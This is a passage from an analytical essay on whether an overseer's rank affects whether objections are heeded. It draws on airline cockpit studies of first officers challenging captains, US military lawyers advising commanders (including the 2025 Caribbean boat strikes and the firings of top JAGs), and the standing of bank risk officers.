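The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81 per cent. The NTSB estimated that captains fly about half of ordinary flights, because pilots take turns. But captains often take the controls in bad weather, and on most airliners only the captain can steer on the ground. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which weather, taxiing errors or a late takeover might explain why the captain was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

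If captains fly half of all such flights, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But captains may fly more than half. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) report that captains flew 37 of the 60 ordinary flights in their study, perhaps in some cases because they knew an observer was coming. At that share, the probability rises to about 4 per cent, and the accident rate with the captain flying would be about four times the rate with the first officer flying, rather than 6.5 times. Either figure suggests a real difference, but both depend on only 15 accidents, and the NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from them.

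A first officer's silence is also only one possible explanation. A captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying. A captain who should abandon a landing he is flying must also give up a plan he is already carrying out.

### What went unchallenged

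In 31 of the 37 accidents, at least one crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The NTSB counted 70 such failures, 54 of them by first officers. Crews were much worse at challenging errors of tactical judgement, such as continuing with a bad approach, than procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. At least 28 of the 51 tactical errors went unchallenged, compared with at least 11 of the 73 procedural errors.

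The NTSB reasoned that nobody can argue with a missed checklist item, whereas telling a captain to abandon a landing may sound like an attack on his authority. A failure to act also gives no obvious signal. The captain may still have several seconds or minutes to act, and the first officer may keep waiting in the hope that he will. At Tenerife, the first officer successfully challenged the captain about a missing clearance, which is the easier kind of error to challenge.

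These numbers do not measure how often first officers fail in general, because the sample excludes flights that landed safely after the first officer caught the captain's mistake. The NTSB also could not tell whether a silent crew member had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing.

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts of 172 accidents. In all but two, at least one crew member mentioned a hazard. That count includes hazards mentioned by the captain and remarks as mild as "lot of birds here", so it does not settle whether first officers stay silent. It also includes the first officer of a TWA flight saying "I hate the altitude jumping around", which was hardly a challenge to the captain, who was looking for the ground and did not respond.

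The same transcripts suggest that how crews respond also matters. Crews responded less favourably to concerns from junior members than from captains. Junior members also raised fewer concerns on flights where the crew listened poorly, although listening explained less than 5 per cent of the variation. They spoke up less at airlines from countries with high *power distance*, where people more readily accept unequal power. Junior crew were about 1.5 times less likely to raise a hazard at an airline 50 points higher on the usual power distance index, which runs from about 0 to 100.

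### Could better challenging prevent a fifth of accidents?

Tarnow compared the cockpit with Milgram's obedience experiments and argued that up to 20 per cent of all airplane accidents might be preventable if first officers monitored and challenged captains as well as possible. The NTSB's numbers allow a rough check of this estimate. Crew errors contributed to 124 of its 293 accidents, or 42 per cent. The share was lower among the largest airlines. *Human Factors*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30 per cent of their 169 accidents between 1983 and 1995. Multiplying each share by the fraction of the 37 accidents that a good challenge might have prevented gives the following.

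| Accidents that a challenge might have prevented | If crews contribute to 42% of accidents | If crews contribute to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure to monitor or challenge (31 of 37) | 35% | 25% |
| A failure right after the last error that caused the accident (19 of 37) | 22% | 15% |
| A failure that the NTSB listed in the probable cause (8 of 37) | 9% | 6% |

Tarnow's 20 per cent is close to the middle row. But every figure in the table assumes that junior pilots would have made all the missing challenges and that captains would have heeded every one in time. If junior pilots had made half of those challenges and half of those had worked, 22 per cent would fall to about 5. The check also assumes that the 37 accidents resemble the others in which crews made errors. Better challenging could probably prevent some accidents, but 20 per cent seems too high.

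### Who catches whose mistakes on ordinary flights?

The main weakness of accident records is that they leave out the challenges that worked, which an observer can see on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from procedure he could see, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, and crews corrected only 18 per cent of them. Dismukes and Berman then compared captains with first officers in each role.

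| Share of the other pilot's deviations that a pilot challenged or corrected | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| While monitoring | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| While flying | 6–7% | 9–10% |

When their job was to monitor, captains caught more than twice as large a share of errors as first officers did. When they were busy flying, captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge the monitoring pilot's errors, according to a 2010 finding by Dismukes and Berman. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a review of 18 studies of crew roles, by Stuart Beveridge and colleagues, that cites this 2010 finding. Because the finding applies only to pilots who were flying, it doesn't show that rank makes no difference.

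Workload alone can't explain why first officers caught less than captains while monitoring, and rank alone can't explain why they didn't also catch less while flying. Experience may account for part of the monitoring gap, since a captain may notice things that a first officer misses, and Berman could not see whether a silent pilot had noticed an error.

In earlier simulator studies by Judith Orasanu, Ute Fischer and their colleagues, which Dismukes and Berman summarise, captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. When the researchers asked pilots why they had let an error pass, both ranks most often said that it was too minor to mention, and next most often that they had not noticed it. Pilots might be reluctant to admit to fear, but many silences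 probably have more ordinary causes.

Beveridge and colleagues concluded that crews seem to perform better with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring. They point out that the flying role gives a pilot some status, so a first officer who wants to correct a flying captain has to overcome both the captain's rank and his role. When the first officer flies, the captain lacks the status of that role but still has enough standing to correct mistakes, and he has more attention to spare for noticing them. One of the studies in the review also found that monitoring pilots were more assertive about an outside threat than about the flying pilot's own error.

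### Experiments with a captain's rank

In 1998 Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas tested whether the title alone makes a pilot seem more competent. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a summary on a website about speaking up at work, they gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on every measure, even teaching ability, which had nothing to do with the post. This supports the idea that people use rank to guess competence, but the students were judging imaginary people on paper and might have behaved differently in a cockpit.

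Fabre and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to a real decision. According to Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, 17 student pilots decided whether to land or *go around* (abandon the landing and climb away) in 50 situations at four levels of risk. In the first round, they decided alone. Then a uniformed captain who flew the Airbus A380 shook each student's hand, told a made-up story about landing in difficult conditions, and left the room. For each situation in the second round, the students chose privately, learned the captain's choice, and then made a final choice. The captain always chose to land except when the risk was extreme.

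According to one of the researchers, writing in The Conversation, the likelihood of landing rose by 19 per cent in moderately risky situations and by 15 per cent in highly risky ones. In the moderately risky cases, the increase appeared before the students knew the captain's choice, perhaps because they wanted to impress him. In the highly risky cases, it appeared only after they had heard his choice, and students who saw him as more authoritative shifted further towards it. How trustworthy they found him made no clear difference. This pattern looks more like reluctance to oppose him than respect for his judgement.

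The captain's influence also led students to safer decisions. In extremely risky situations, students deciding alone chose to land 30 per cent of the time, but that fell to 8 per cent once they knew the captain wanted to go around. A steep gradient, though dangerous when the captain is wrong, can restrain an overconfident junior when the captain is right. The experiment paired beginners with one of the most prestigious kinds of captain, so its effects are probably larger than in a typical crew. Since every student decided alone first, practice may explain part of the change.

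In a simulator study published in 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen tested whether first officers would take control when the captain could no longer fly. Captains pretended to become incapacitated while landing, and as Fabre notes, nearly one in four first officers failed to take over. The paper concerned subtle or partial incapacitation, in which a pilot stops responding properly but does not collapse, so some first officers may not have realised what was happening. The figure alone also does not show whether captains would have been quicker to take over from a first officer. Fabre thinks a new study would probably produce a less worrying result.

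### Training captains to listen

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer had voiced concern about the fuel several times. After this and similar accidents, NASA held a workshop in 1979, and airlines began to offer courses in *crew resource management* (CRM) in the early 1980s. CRM teaches crews to use everything their members know, which includes training captains to invite and accept challenges and juniors to make them.

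A full programme, as the NTSB describes it, starts with lectures and group exercises. Whole crews then practise realistic flights in a simulator and watch recordings of themselves. Afterwards, instructors and managers are supposed to keep reinforcing the lessons during ordinary work. Research by NASA and the US aviation regulator found that without repeated training, attitudes tended to revert. The NTSB also suggested that the flying pilot should sometimes make a deliberate mistake in the simulator so that the monitoring pilot can practise challenging it.

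The evidence that CRM works is indirect because crashes are too rare to be the outcome measured in an ordinary trial. Noort and colleagues compared accident transcripts from before and after 1981, roughly when CRM courses began. Crews in the later accidents responded better to concerns but raised hazards less often. Perhaps captains listened the first time, so crews had less need to repeat their warnings. Or perhaps CRM prevented the accidents in which someone would have spoken up, so accidents where crews said less make up more of the later sample. Flight engineers were also disappearing from cockpits, leaving one fewer person to raise concerns. Both trends were strongest at airlines from countries with low power distance, so the courses may have worked less well where hierarchies were steeper.

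More than twenty years after the first courses, Berman found on his flights that monitoring first officers still caught less than half the share that captains caught. He and Dismukes worried that CRM had become a formality at airlines that were cutting costs. More recent work supports the emphasis on listening. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) found that aviation crews who engaged with a concern could build a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), analysed 412 incidents and linked listening to less severe outcomes.

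Having flown together before may also help. Of the 16 accidents for which the NTSB knew whether the pilots had flown together, 7 happened on their first flight together. At four airlines it checked, only about 3 to 10 per cent of flights had such a new pairing. In Berman's observations, crews on their first flight together made about 22 deviations, compared with 14 for other crews. Both comparisons involve few flights, and familiarity may improve coordination without making first officers more willing to challenge captains.

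### A script for objecting

*Graded assertiveness* gives a junior crew member a sequence of statements, each harder to ignore than the last. Robert Besco, a pilot and psychologist, proposed a well-known version with four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A first officer whose captain is landing too fast might use it like this:

1. *Probe*: ask whether the captain has seen the airspeed.
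2. *Alert*: say that the aircraft is 20 knots too fast and could run off the end of the runway.
3. *Challenge*: tell the captain to go around.
4. *Emergency*: announce "I have control" and fly the aircraft.

The script lets a nervous person start with a hint but makes clear that more should follow. Before the 1982 Air Florida crash in Washington, the first officer asked "that don't seem right, does it?" and gave several similar warnings, but never went much beyond hinting.

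It is less clear that teaching people to be assertive changes what happens. The medical trials of this training had mixed results, and Milanovich and colleagues doubted that it could do much on its own. As Psych Safety explains their argument, a senior listener may think an assertive junior has forgotten their place and respond with hostility. If so, an airline that trains only half the crew should train its captains rather than its first officers.

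The *two-challenge rule* limits how long the sequence can last. If the flying pilot does not respond adequately to two challenges, the other pilot assumes that something is wrong and takes control. The rule draws heavily on the research on incapacitated captains. Under it, the first officer does not have to decide whether the captain is ill, distracted or just stubborn before acting.

The word *adequately* makes the rule hard to apply. At Tenerife, the captain answered the flight engineer confidently but wrongly. On First Air flight 6560 in 2011, the first officer repeatedly warned that the aircraft was off course and suggested going around. Fabre writes that the captain, who had far more Arctic experience, believed the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. The plane crashed, killing twelve people. If any coherent reply counts as adequate, the rule would not have applied in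 either case. But if the reply must be correct, the first officer has to judge that the captain is wrong, which is the original problem.

The person who objects may also be unable to act. Noort and colleagues describe a cargo flight whose flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light near the runway. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The rule is meant for cases like this, where two warnings are ignored, but taking control was not part of the engineer's job. The case for the rule seems to rest more on such incidents than on trials.

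### Either pilot can stop a landing

Airlines have given first officers a veto over one decision, whether to continue a landing. If either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew must abandon the landing, whatever that pilot's rank. The rule is deliberately asymmetric, because continuing requires both pilots to accept it.

Crews are supposed to go around whenever an approach is *unstable*, meaning its speed, height or another important measure is outside set limits at a certain point above the ground. They rarely do. A 2011 study cited in The Conversation found that 3.5 per cent of approaches were unstable, and pilots landed anyway in 95 per cent of the cases that called for a go-around. Berman saw 11 unstable approaches in his 60 flights. Two became stable before the final checkpoint, one crew went around, and eight crews continued.

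Rank is not the main reason pilots continue unstable approaches, because captains can go around without asking anyone and they continue as well. Landing saves fuel and helps the flight arrive on time, and a pilot who has got away with a bad approach on a long runway may expect to get away with the next one. About one go-around in ten has a hazardous outcome, and all eight of the unstable approaches that Berman saw pilots continue became stable before touchdown, though one did so only at 200 feet. Still, the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, estimates that going around could have prevented 83 per cent of the cases between 2000 and 2015 in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

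Rank seems to affect who calls for a go-around. Studies have found that first officers do so less often than captains, and pilots in a 2017 study described pressure from the rest of the crew to land and unease about questioning a colleague's judgement. Even when someone makes the call, the crew can act on it too late. On Aeroflot flight 9981, as Noort and colleagues recount, the copilot said "let's… go around", and the captain asked why. He agreed soon after, but there was no longer enough time.

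Dismukes and Berman suggest making the call easier by requiring monitoring pilots to state the exact problem early, for example "twenty knots fast". A first officer can read out a number without seeming to criticise anyone, and the captain still has time to correct the problem. None of the monitoring pilots on the unstable approaches made such a call, and their airlines did not require it. Dismukes and Berman also warn that if an airline forbids unstable landings but presses its pilots hard to be on time, the pilots will conclude that it is not serious about the rule.

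## Does a military lawyer's rank change whether commanders listen?

A first officer can take the controls from the captain as a last resort, but a military lawyer can only advise. The United States has about 5,000 uniformed lawyers on active duty, called *judge advocates* or JAGs. Many work inside the headquarters whose plans they review, and those plans may include targets that an AI system has suggested. These embedded overseers can prevent an action only by persuading someone who usually outranks them.

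### Lawyers advise, commanders decide

The usual summary of the relationship is "JAGs advise; commanders decide". *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the commander decides between *lawful* options. On that view, a commander may overrule a lawyer who calls a strike unwise, but not one who calls it illegal. But judge advocates interviewed for *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*, a 2025 CNN report by Bertrand, accepted that they can only formally record that an action is illegal, not stop a commander from going ahead. The main argument for leaving the decision with the commander is that the commander answers for everything the unit does, whatever the lawyer advised.

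Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders "at the appropriate level". The phrase most naturally describes which commanders should have a lawyer, and it sets no minimum rank for the lawyer. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its military has long followed the rule, according to *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* (Maurer, 2025). US statutes forbid anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with a judge advocate's independent advice.

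Military lawyers can be several ranks below the officers they advise. US generals and admirals have between one and four stars, and a colonel ranks just below one star. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, has four stars, and by law his legal counsel has one. The heads of the regional commands also have four, and at US Southern Command in 2025 the senior lawyer was a colonel. The Judge Advocate General who heads each service's legal branch has two or three stars, but advises the service's leaders on matters such as personnel and legislation and does not advise commanders in the field.

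Commanders still often rely on much more junior lawyers. One legal adviser told the researcher Craig Jones that they had given input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*. Input doesn't always change a decision, but Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why it might. A commander who knows less law than the lawyer has good reason to follow the lawyer's advice, which gives the lawyer some real authority even without formal authority. That real authority should shrink when the commander badly wants a particular answer or can get a second legal opinion from someone more senior.

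### The lawyers' own chain

Lawyers at different headquarters can talk to one another without going through their commanders. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, explains how this works with a hypothetical in which the general commanding the 82nd Airborne Division receives an order to send armed soldiers on patrol with local police and doubts that it is lawful.

1. She asks the division's senior lawyer, a colonel, to look into it.
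2. The colonel contacts the lawyer at the corps, the next headquarters up. The question may then climb to the lawyer at Army Forces Command, and from there to the chairman's legal counsel or the Defense Department's general counsel.
3. The lawyers try to find out whether anyone advised the person who first issued the order, and whether they themselves think it lawful.
4. If they agree that it is lawful, the colonel reassures the general. If they don't, the lawyer at the top advises the person who issued the order to change or withdraw it.

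This second channel lets a colonel's doubt reach the Pentagon without the colonel confronting a general. But only the lawyer at the Pentagon end speaks to someone who can withdraw the order. Maurer, a retired Army judge advocate, argues that lawyers in the field therefore cannot be the main defence against unlawful orders from above. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, and disobeying an order is a crime unless the order is patently unlawful. The colonel's client is the Defense Department, not the general, and a colonel who advised the general to disobey might be helping her commit an offence. Military defence lawyers can't advise her until someone has started proceedings against her.

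He concedes that a real colonel might ignore these risks and advise her anyway. Still, promoting the colonel would not remove any of them. The colonel is limited by being several headquarters away from the person who gave the order. An equally junior lawyer who worked beside that person could object before the order went out. But no US law requires a field headquarters to have a lawyer, so a defence secretary could remove field lawyers by administrative order.

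### Who writes the appraisal

An Army lawyer who advises a combat unit has two supervisors. As Cohen explains in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), a more senior lawyer assesses the lawyer's performance, and the unit's commander assesses the lawyer's potential. The commander's assessment matters more because it ranks the lawyer against other officers of the same grade, and promotion boards give that ranking more weight than almost anything else. Officers who don't get enough high rankings have to leave the Army.

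Cohen imagines a lawyer four months into a deployment. The commander wakes the lawyer to approve a drone strike on a target who is standing slightly too close to a building. Well over a hundred people have a personal stake in the target's death, and everyone in the room is watching the lawyer. The lawyer thinks the right answer is no but could, with some creativity, justify a yes, and the commander will soon write the lawyer's appraisal. The commander may see a request for a senior lawyer's help as disloyalty. The senior lawyer may face the same pressure, because a commander normally writes that lawyer's appraisal too.

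In the threshold model, a commander's appraisal of the lawyer raises $c$, the personal penalty for objecting. A general who outranks the lawyer but has no say in the lawyer's promotion should be easier to contradict than a lieutenant colonel who has one. Cohen therefore wants the Army to remove commanders from the appraisals without changing the lawyer's rank. He also wants clearer ethical rules for lawyers whose commanders pressure them to say yes.

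Cohen's article shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it changes lawyers' advice. He was an Army captain studying law when he wrote it. He based the drone scene loosely on his own observations and another judge advocate's account, and much of his evidence on appraisals is officers' general complaints about Army promotions. He gives no figures comparing the later careers of lawyers who said no with those who said yes. His remedy might have a drawback, since a lawyer who depends only on other lawyers for promotion has less reason to help the commander find a lawful way to do the job.

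Laura Dickinson, a law professor, drew a more hopeful picture in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), based on interviews with US judge advocates who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. She asked what allows lawyers inside a military unit to make it follow the law of war, and linked compliance to four features of the organisation:

- The lawyers work closely with the people who carry out operations.
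- They understand the rules and feel committed to them.
- They belong to a hierarchy of their own, separate from the commander's.
- They can help to reward people who comply or penalise people who don't.

High rank is not among the four. The first and third are also in tension, because a lawyer who lives and works with a unit may come to share its aims. If Cohen is right about appraisals, the separate hierarchy that Dickinson valued was less independent than it seemed.

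Her sample was small, and the lawyers were describing their own effectiveness. A lawyer is likely to remember talking a commander out of a strike, but won't know about strikes that nobody mentioned to them. The lawyer also can't know whether the commander would have held back anyway. The interviews are better evidence of how lawyers gain influence than of how much they have.

### Lawyers who answer to other lawyers

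Israel separates its military lawyers from commanders more firmly. They belong to a corps headed by the Military Advocate General, and on legal questions they answer to that officer rather than to the commanders they advise. The Military Advocate General takes guidance on the law from the civilian Attorney General and otherwise serves under the chief of staff. Israel's government describes the corps's legal guidance as binding on the whole military. So on paper, a captain's "no" carries the authority of the corps, and the captain's own rank matters much less.

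Even so, in 2013 an Israeli state commission under Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court judge, recommended giving the Military Advocate General a fixed term and a fixed rank. A lawyer who can't be promoted in the post has one less reason to please whoever decides promotions. Binding advice may still be bad, and critics of Israel's campaigns in Gaza accuse its military lawyers of approving too much. The two countries' wars and rules differ too much for a comparison of their records to show the effect of independence alone.

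The US military has made a similar change in its criminal courts. Commanders used to decide whether to prosecute soldiers for serious crimes. In 2021 an official commission found that too many commanders had mishandled allegations of sexual misconduct, and in 2023 an executive order gave the decision in such cases to independent military prosecutors. Their decisions bind the command, so a prosecutor no longer needs enough rank to persuade a general. Cohen thinks it is too early to judge the results. A prosecutor also has weeks or months to decide, whereas the lawyer in Cohen's drone scene has minutes.

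### From two stars to three and back

The rank of the services' top lawyers has gone up and down while their job stayed much the same, so their history looks at first like an experiment on the effects of rank.

After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the White House and the Justice Department advised that interrogation methods widely regarded as torture were legal. Several Judges Advocate General warned against these methods. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, writes that these officers had two stars and were often too junior to attend meetings on the policy. A former senior defence official told Bertrand that a two-star officer at a high-level meeting sits against the wall rather than at the table, and that some meetings admit only officers with three or four stars.

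In 2008 Congress required the Judge Advocates General, the services' top lawyers, to hold three stars. The law had previously required at least two, so presidents could already appoint three-star lawyers. The Justice Department's *Promotions of Judge Advocates General Under Section 543* (2008) concluded that the new rule applied only to future appointments and that lawyers already in post could finish their terms with two stars. In *Pulling Rank*, a commentary written just after the act passed, Hansen argued that a higher-ranking officer is harder to ignore in the Pentagon. He also noted that Congress had increased the number of senior posts at the same time. Without that increase, he thought, the services would probably have kept their scarce three-star posts for other officers.

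The defence act for 2017 dropped the requirement that the services' top lawyers hold three-star rank, as part of a general effort to reduce the number of generals and admirals. The services kept appointing three-star lawyers until February 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had already retired. Hegseth announced that the posts would go back to two stars, a change that needed no new law, to curb "the inflation of military generals". Two-star officers have since filled all three posts.

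Congress responded in the defence act for 2026, which requires the defence secretary to notify Congress and give a reason within five days after a Judge Advocate General's removal takes effect. The rule makes a dismissal more embarrassing but does not prevent it.

| Change | Legal minimum | Usual rank | What else was changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | Two stars | Two | After 2001, new Justice Department opinions on detainees |
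| 2008 act | Three stars for new appointees | Three, as new appointees arrived | New legal protection for military lawyers' advice, and a new president in 2009 |
| 2017 act | None set | Three | Cuts to the number of generals, and a new president in 2017 |
| 2025 dismissals | None set | Two | Open hostility to military lawyers, and a new order on who interprets the law |
| 2026 act | None set | Two | Notice to Congress after a removal |

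The lawyers' rank always changed alongside other things, so this history can't show the effect of rank alone. For example, Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight* recounts that after the detainee scandals, Congress both raised the top lawyers' rank and prohibited interference with their advice. If the lawyers had more influence afterwards, the cause could have been either change, or the scandals themselves, which had shown the possible consequences of ignoring them.

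Lawyers of the same rank also had very different results. In January 2003 the defence secretary set up a working group on interrogation after judge advocates complained, so their objections had reached him even though they had only two stars. The group's lawyers then largely supported the harsh methods. But in 2006 the top military lawyers, who still had two stars, rejected those methods in public, where they no longer depended on an invitation to a Pentagon meeting. Maurer credits them with helping to change both policy and law.

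In 2025, three-star rank did not get the Army's top lawyer a hearing either. Lieutenant General Joseph Berger questioned the use of Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement, and Bertrand's sources say the Defense Department's acting general counsel told him to stop meddling in state affairs. When Berger's office tried to discuss the mass dismissal of recently hired civilian staff, the same official would speak only to the Army's top civilian lawyer. Hegseth dismissed Berger within weeks. Berger's objections may not have been the reason, because a social media account had just accused him of breaking Hegseth's rules against diversity programmes, an accusation the Army denied.

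The way top military lawyers are chosen also makes it hard to tell whether commanders listen to them because of their rank. Richard Harding, a former top lawyer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that more than 90 per cent of the officers on the boards that choose the top lawyers are not lawyers. Most have commanded units. A three-star lawyer has therefore spent a career earning the approval of commanders, and may have been promoted partly for being tactful or accommodating, which could also explain why commanders listen.

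Even when the outcome is known, it can be hard to tell whether commanders listened to their lawyers. Before President Trump visited Fort Bragg in June 2025, the White House asked for a parade of all 50,000 soldiers stationed there, and the base's lawyers advised strongly against it. The parade did not happen, but according to Bertrand's source, this was because there was too little time to organise it. The lawyers had also warned against political displays, but campaign-style merchandise was on sale and some soldiers cheered and jeered during the speech.

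Rank probably helps an objection reach the person who decides, which is the third of the five steps. If a meeting admits only three-star officers, a two-star lawyer can't attend. But whoever runs the meeting can change who is invited, as Berger's office found, and a lawyer who attends can still be dismissed.

### A colonel's objection at Southern Command

In August 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to attack boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes*, which relays an NBC News investigation, reports that Marine Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior lawyer at US Southern Command in Miami, objected. He reportedly warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the service members involved to legal risk. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people. By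 the time NBC published its report, 20 strikes had killed at least 80.

The Pentagon denies this account. Its spokesman said that no lawyer who knew about the operations, at Southern Command or elsewhere, had raised concerns about their legality with any lawyer in the chain of command. He had earlier told CNN that lawyers advised before the strikes began that they were permissible. NBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

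If NBC's sources are right, the first two steps worked, because the colonel noticed a problem and objected before anyone had died. The failure then came at step three if senior officials never properly considered his objection, or at step four if they knowingly overrode it. Either way, an adviser could not stop the strikes himself, so they could go ahead unless someone with the power to halt them agreed with him.

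He was also objecting on a question that the government normally settles well above a colonel's level. According to Just Security, a regional command usually drafts a plan, and senior lawyers from several departments examine whether the country has a legal basis for using force. The command's own lawyers help check that the orders and specific targets comply with the law, and a colonel's expertise counts most there. But the dispute over the boats was about the senior lawyers' question, whether the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels at all. The Justice Department wrote an opinion saying that it was, and Defense Department lawyers deferred to it.

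An executive order of February 2025 had made such deference more likely. It makes the president's and the Attorney General's opinions on the law "controlling" for all employees of the executive branch, none of whom may present a contrary view as the position of the United States without permission. Read narrowly, the order leaves a lawyer free to disagree in private, but Just Security reads it as effectively ending independent legal assessment. On either reading, a lawyer can take an objection to the top of the lawyers' own chain and get an answer that nobody below may officially contradict.

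A general in the colonel's place might have been included in the earlier discussions but probably would not have changed the decision, because the order came from the president. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the four-star head of Southern Command, announced in October that he would leave after less than a year in a job that usually lasts about three. Just Security cites reports that he too had expressed concern about the legality of the strikes. If he had, his rank and operational command were not enough to stop them either.

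Meagher's case, if the reports are accurate, is only one way legal review can fail. Before those reports appeared, Maurer suggested that the lawyers might not have been consulted, might have been ignored, might have given in to groupthink or might have had to accept a conclusion from above. Higher rank would help most with the first two. It could do little about groupthink, and might make it worse if senior lawyers are closer to the people who made the plan.

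### "Roadblocks"

When reporters asked about the dismissals, Hegseth said he was removing "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He objects that military lawyers had too much influence. He has written that in Iraq in 2005, lawyers told his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he was aiming it at them with intent to fire. Hegseth told his soldiers to ignore the rule because he thought it would get people killed. Tim Parlatore, his lawyer and adviser, argues that military lawyers' recommendations carry too much weight and get too little scrutiny. He says commanders lose their posts on such advice, and the only public explanation is a loss of confidence.

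Giving lawyers more influence is not always safer, because an objection based on a mistaken view of the law can get soldiers killed. David French, a former Army judge advocate, wrote in 2015 that the rules then in force had taken combat decisions away from experienced soldiers and given them to "far less experienced lawyers". Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, warned in 2021 that nearly 20 years of restrictive counterterrorism rules had accustomed commanders and lawyers to limits much tighter than the law of war requires.

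But lawyers only help to write the rules of engagement. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy head of the Air Force's lawyers, has pointed out that commanders and civilian leaders approve them. Some of the anger at lawyers may therefore be better directed at the commanders who adopted their advice.

French's complaint also seems to conflict with the story of the two-star generals who couldn't get into the room, because he described fairly junior officers whose advice effectively decided what happened in combat. Both accounts could be accurate. On a routine strike, a commander gains little by ignoring a lawyer and may want legal cover, so even a captain's advice can settle the matter. When a president or defence secretary badly wants something, they have much more to gain by going ahead, and even a general's advice may change nothing. The model in which a boss keeps a promise only while it benefits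 the boss predicts the same pattern, in which the boss's stakes matter more than the adviser's rank.

Part of the case for independence is that lawyers give less candid advice when they are afraid. West argues that the dismissals taught every lower-ranking lawyer that an unwelcome opinion can end a career, and proposes restoring the third star and allowing dismissal only for good cause. Two judge advocates told Bertrand that they had become more nervous about voicing independent opinions. A third said that no lawyer was "trying to rock the boat or get noticed". Steven Lepper, a retired deputy head of the Air Force's lawyers, fears that commanders will stop listening to legal advice because following it could now get them into trouble.

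Departures since then are harder to interpret. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he would retire nearly a year early. Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, calls his retirement the latest in a series of high-profile departures of military leaders and lawyers. Widmar gave personal reasons, which may be the whole explanation.

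Fear can also push lawyers to object. A Navy lawyer told Bertrand that it was unwise to stray far from what you know to be correct, because another administration will one day look back at what you approved. The simple threshold rule leaves out this penalty for silence. The penalty may be weaker than the threat of dismissal, since a boss can dismiss a lawyer this week and a later review may never happen.

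French, who had complained ten years earlier that lawyers had too much say in combat, did not welcome the dismissals. He wrote that removing lawyers leaves the rules unchanged and can make the advice worse.

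## Do compliance and risk officers with more standing prevent more harm?

The effect of an overseer's standing is easier to measure in banks than among military lawyers. There are many banks to compare, listed US banks must disclose their best-paid executives' pay, and a bank that takes too much risk eventually has to report the losses. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2008, economists have used these records to study whether banks with more powerful risk officers lost less.

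A *chief risk officer* estimates how much a company could lose and sets limits on what its traders and lenders may do. A *compliance officer* trains staff in the law and the company's own rules, handles complaints and investigates suspected breaches. Both can often block, for example, a trade above the limit or a suspicious new client, but a chief executive can usually override them.

Large companies also embed risk and compliance staff in their business units. An officer in a mortgage division sits near the people who approve loans, so may hear about problems early. Such an officer often reports to two people. A *full* (or "solid") reporting line leads to the boss who assigns and appraises the officer's work and decides their pay. A *dotted* line leads to someone who is entitled to information, and perhaps to give an opinion at appraisal time, but doesn't make those decisions. An officer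 with a full line to the head of mortgages and a dotted line to the chief risk officer can take objections to either, but the head of mortgages still controls the officer's career.

In many companies, the top lawyer oversees compliance. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2026) surveyed 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries. According to a summary by the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), 64 per cent of them oversee compliance and 84 per cent report to the chief executive. The 64 per cent is not the share of compliance officers who report to a lawyer, because some companies have no separate compliance officer and in others the top lawyer does both jobs. In a survey of nearly 1,000 risk and compliance professionals by NAVEX (2025), a compliance software company, only 64 per cent said that their board receives periodic reports on compliance.

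### Pay as a measure of power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US banking groups, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each bank into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone with the same duties under another title
- whether that person was an executive officer
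- whether that person was one of the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

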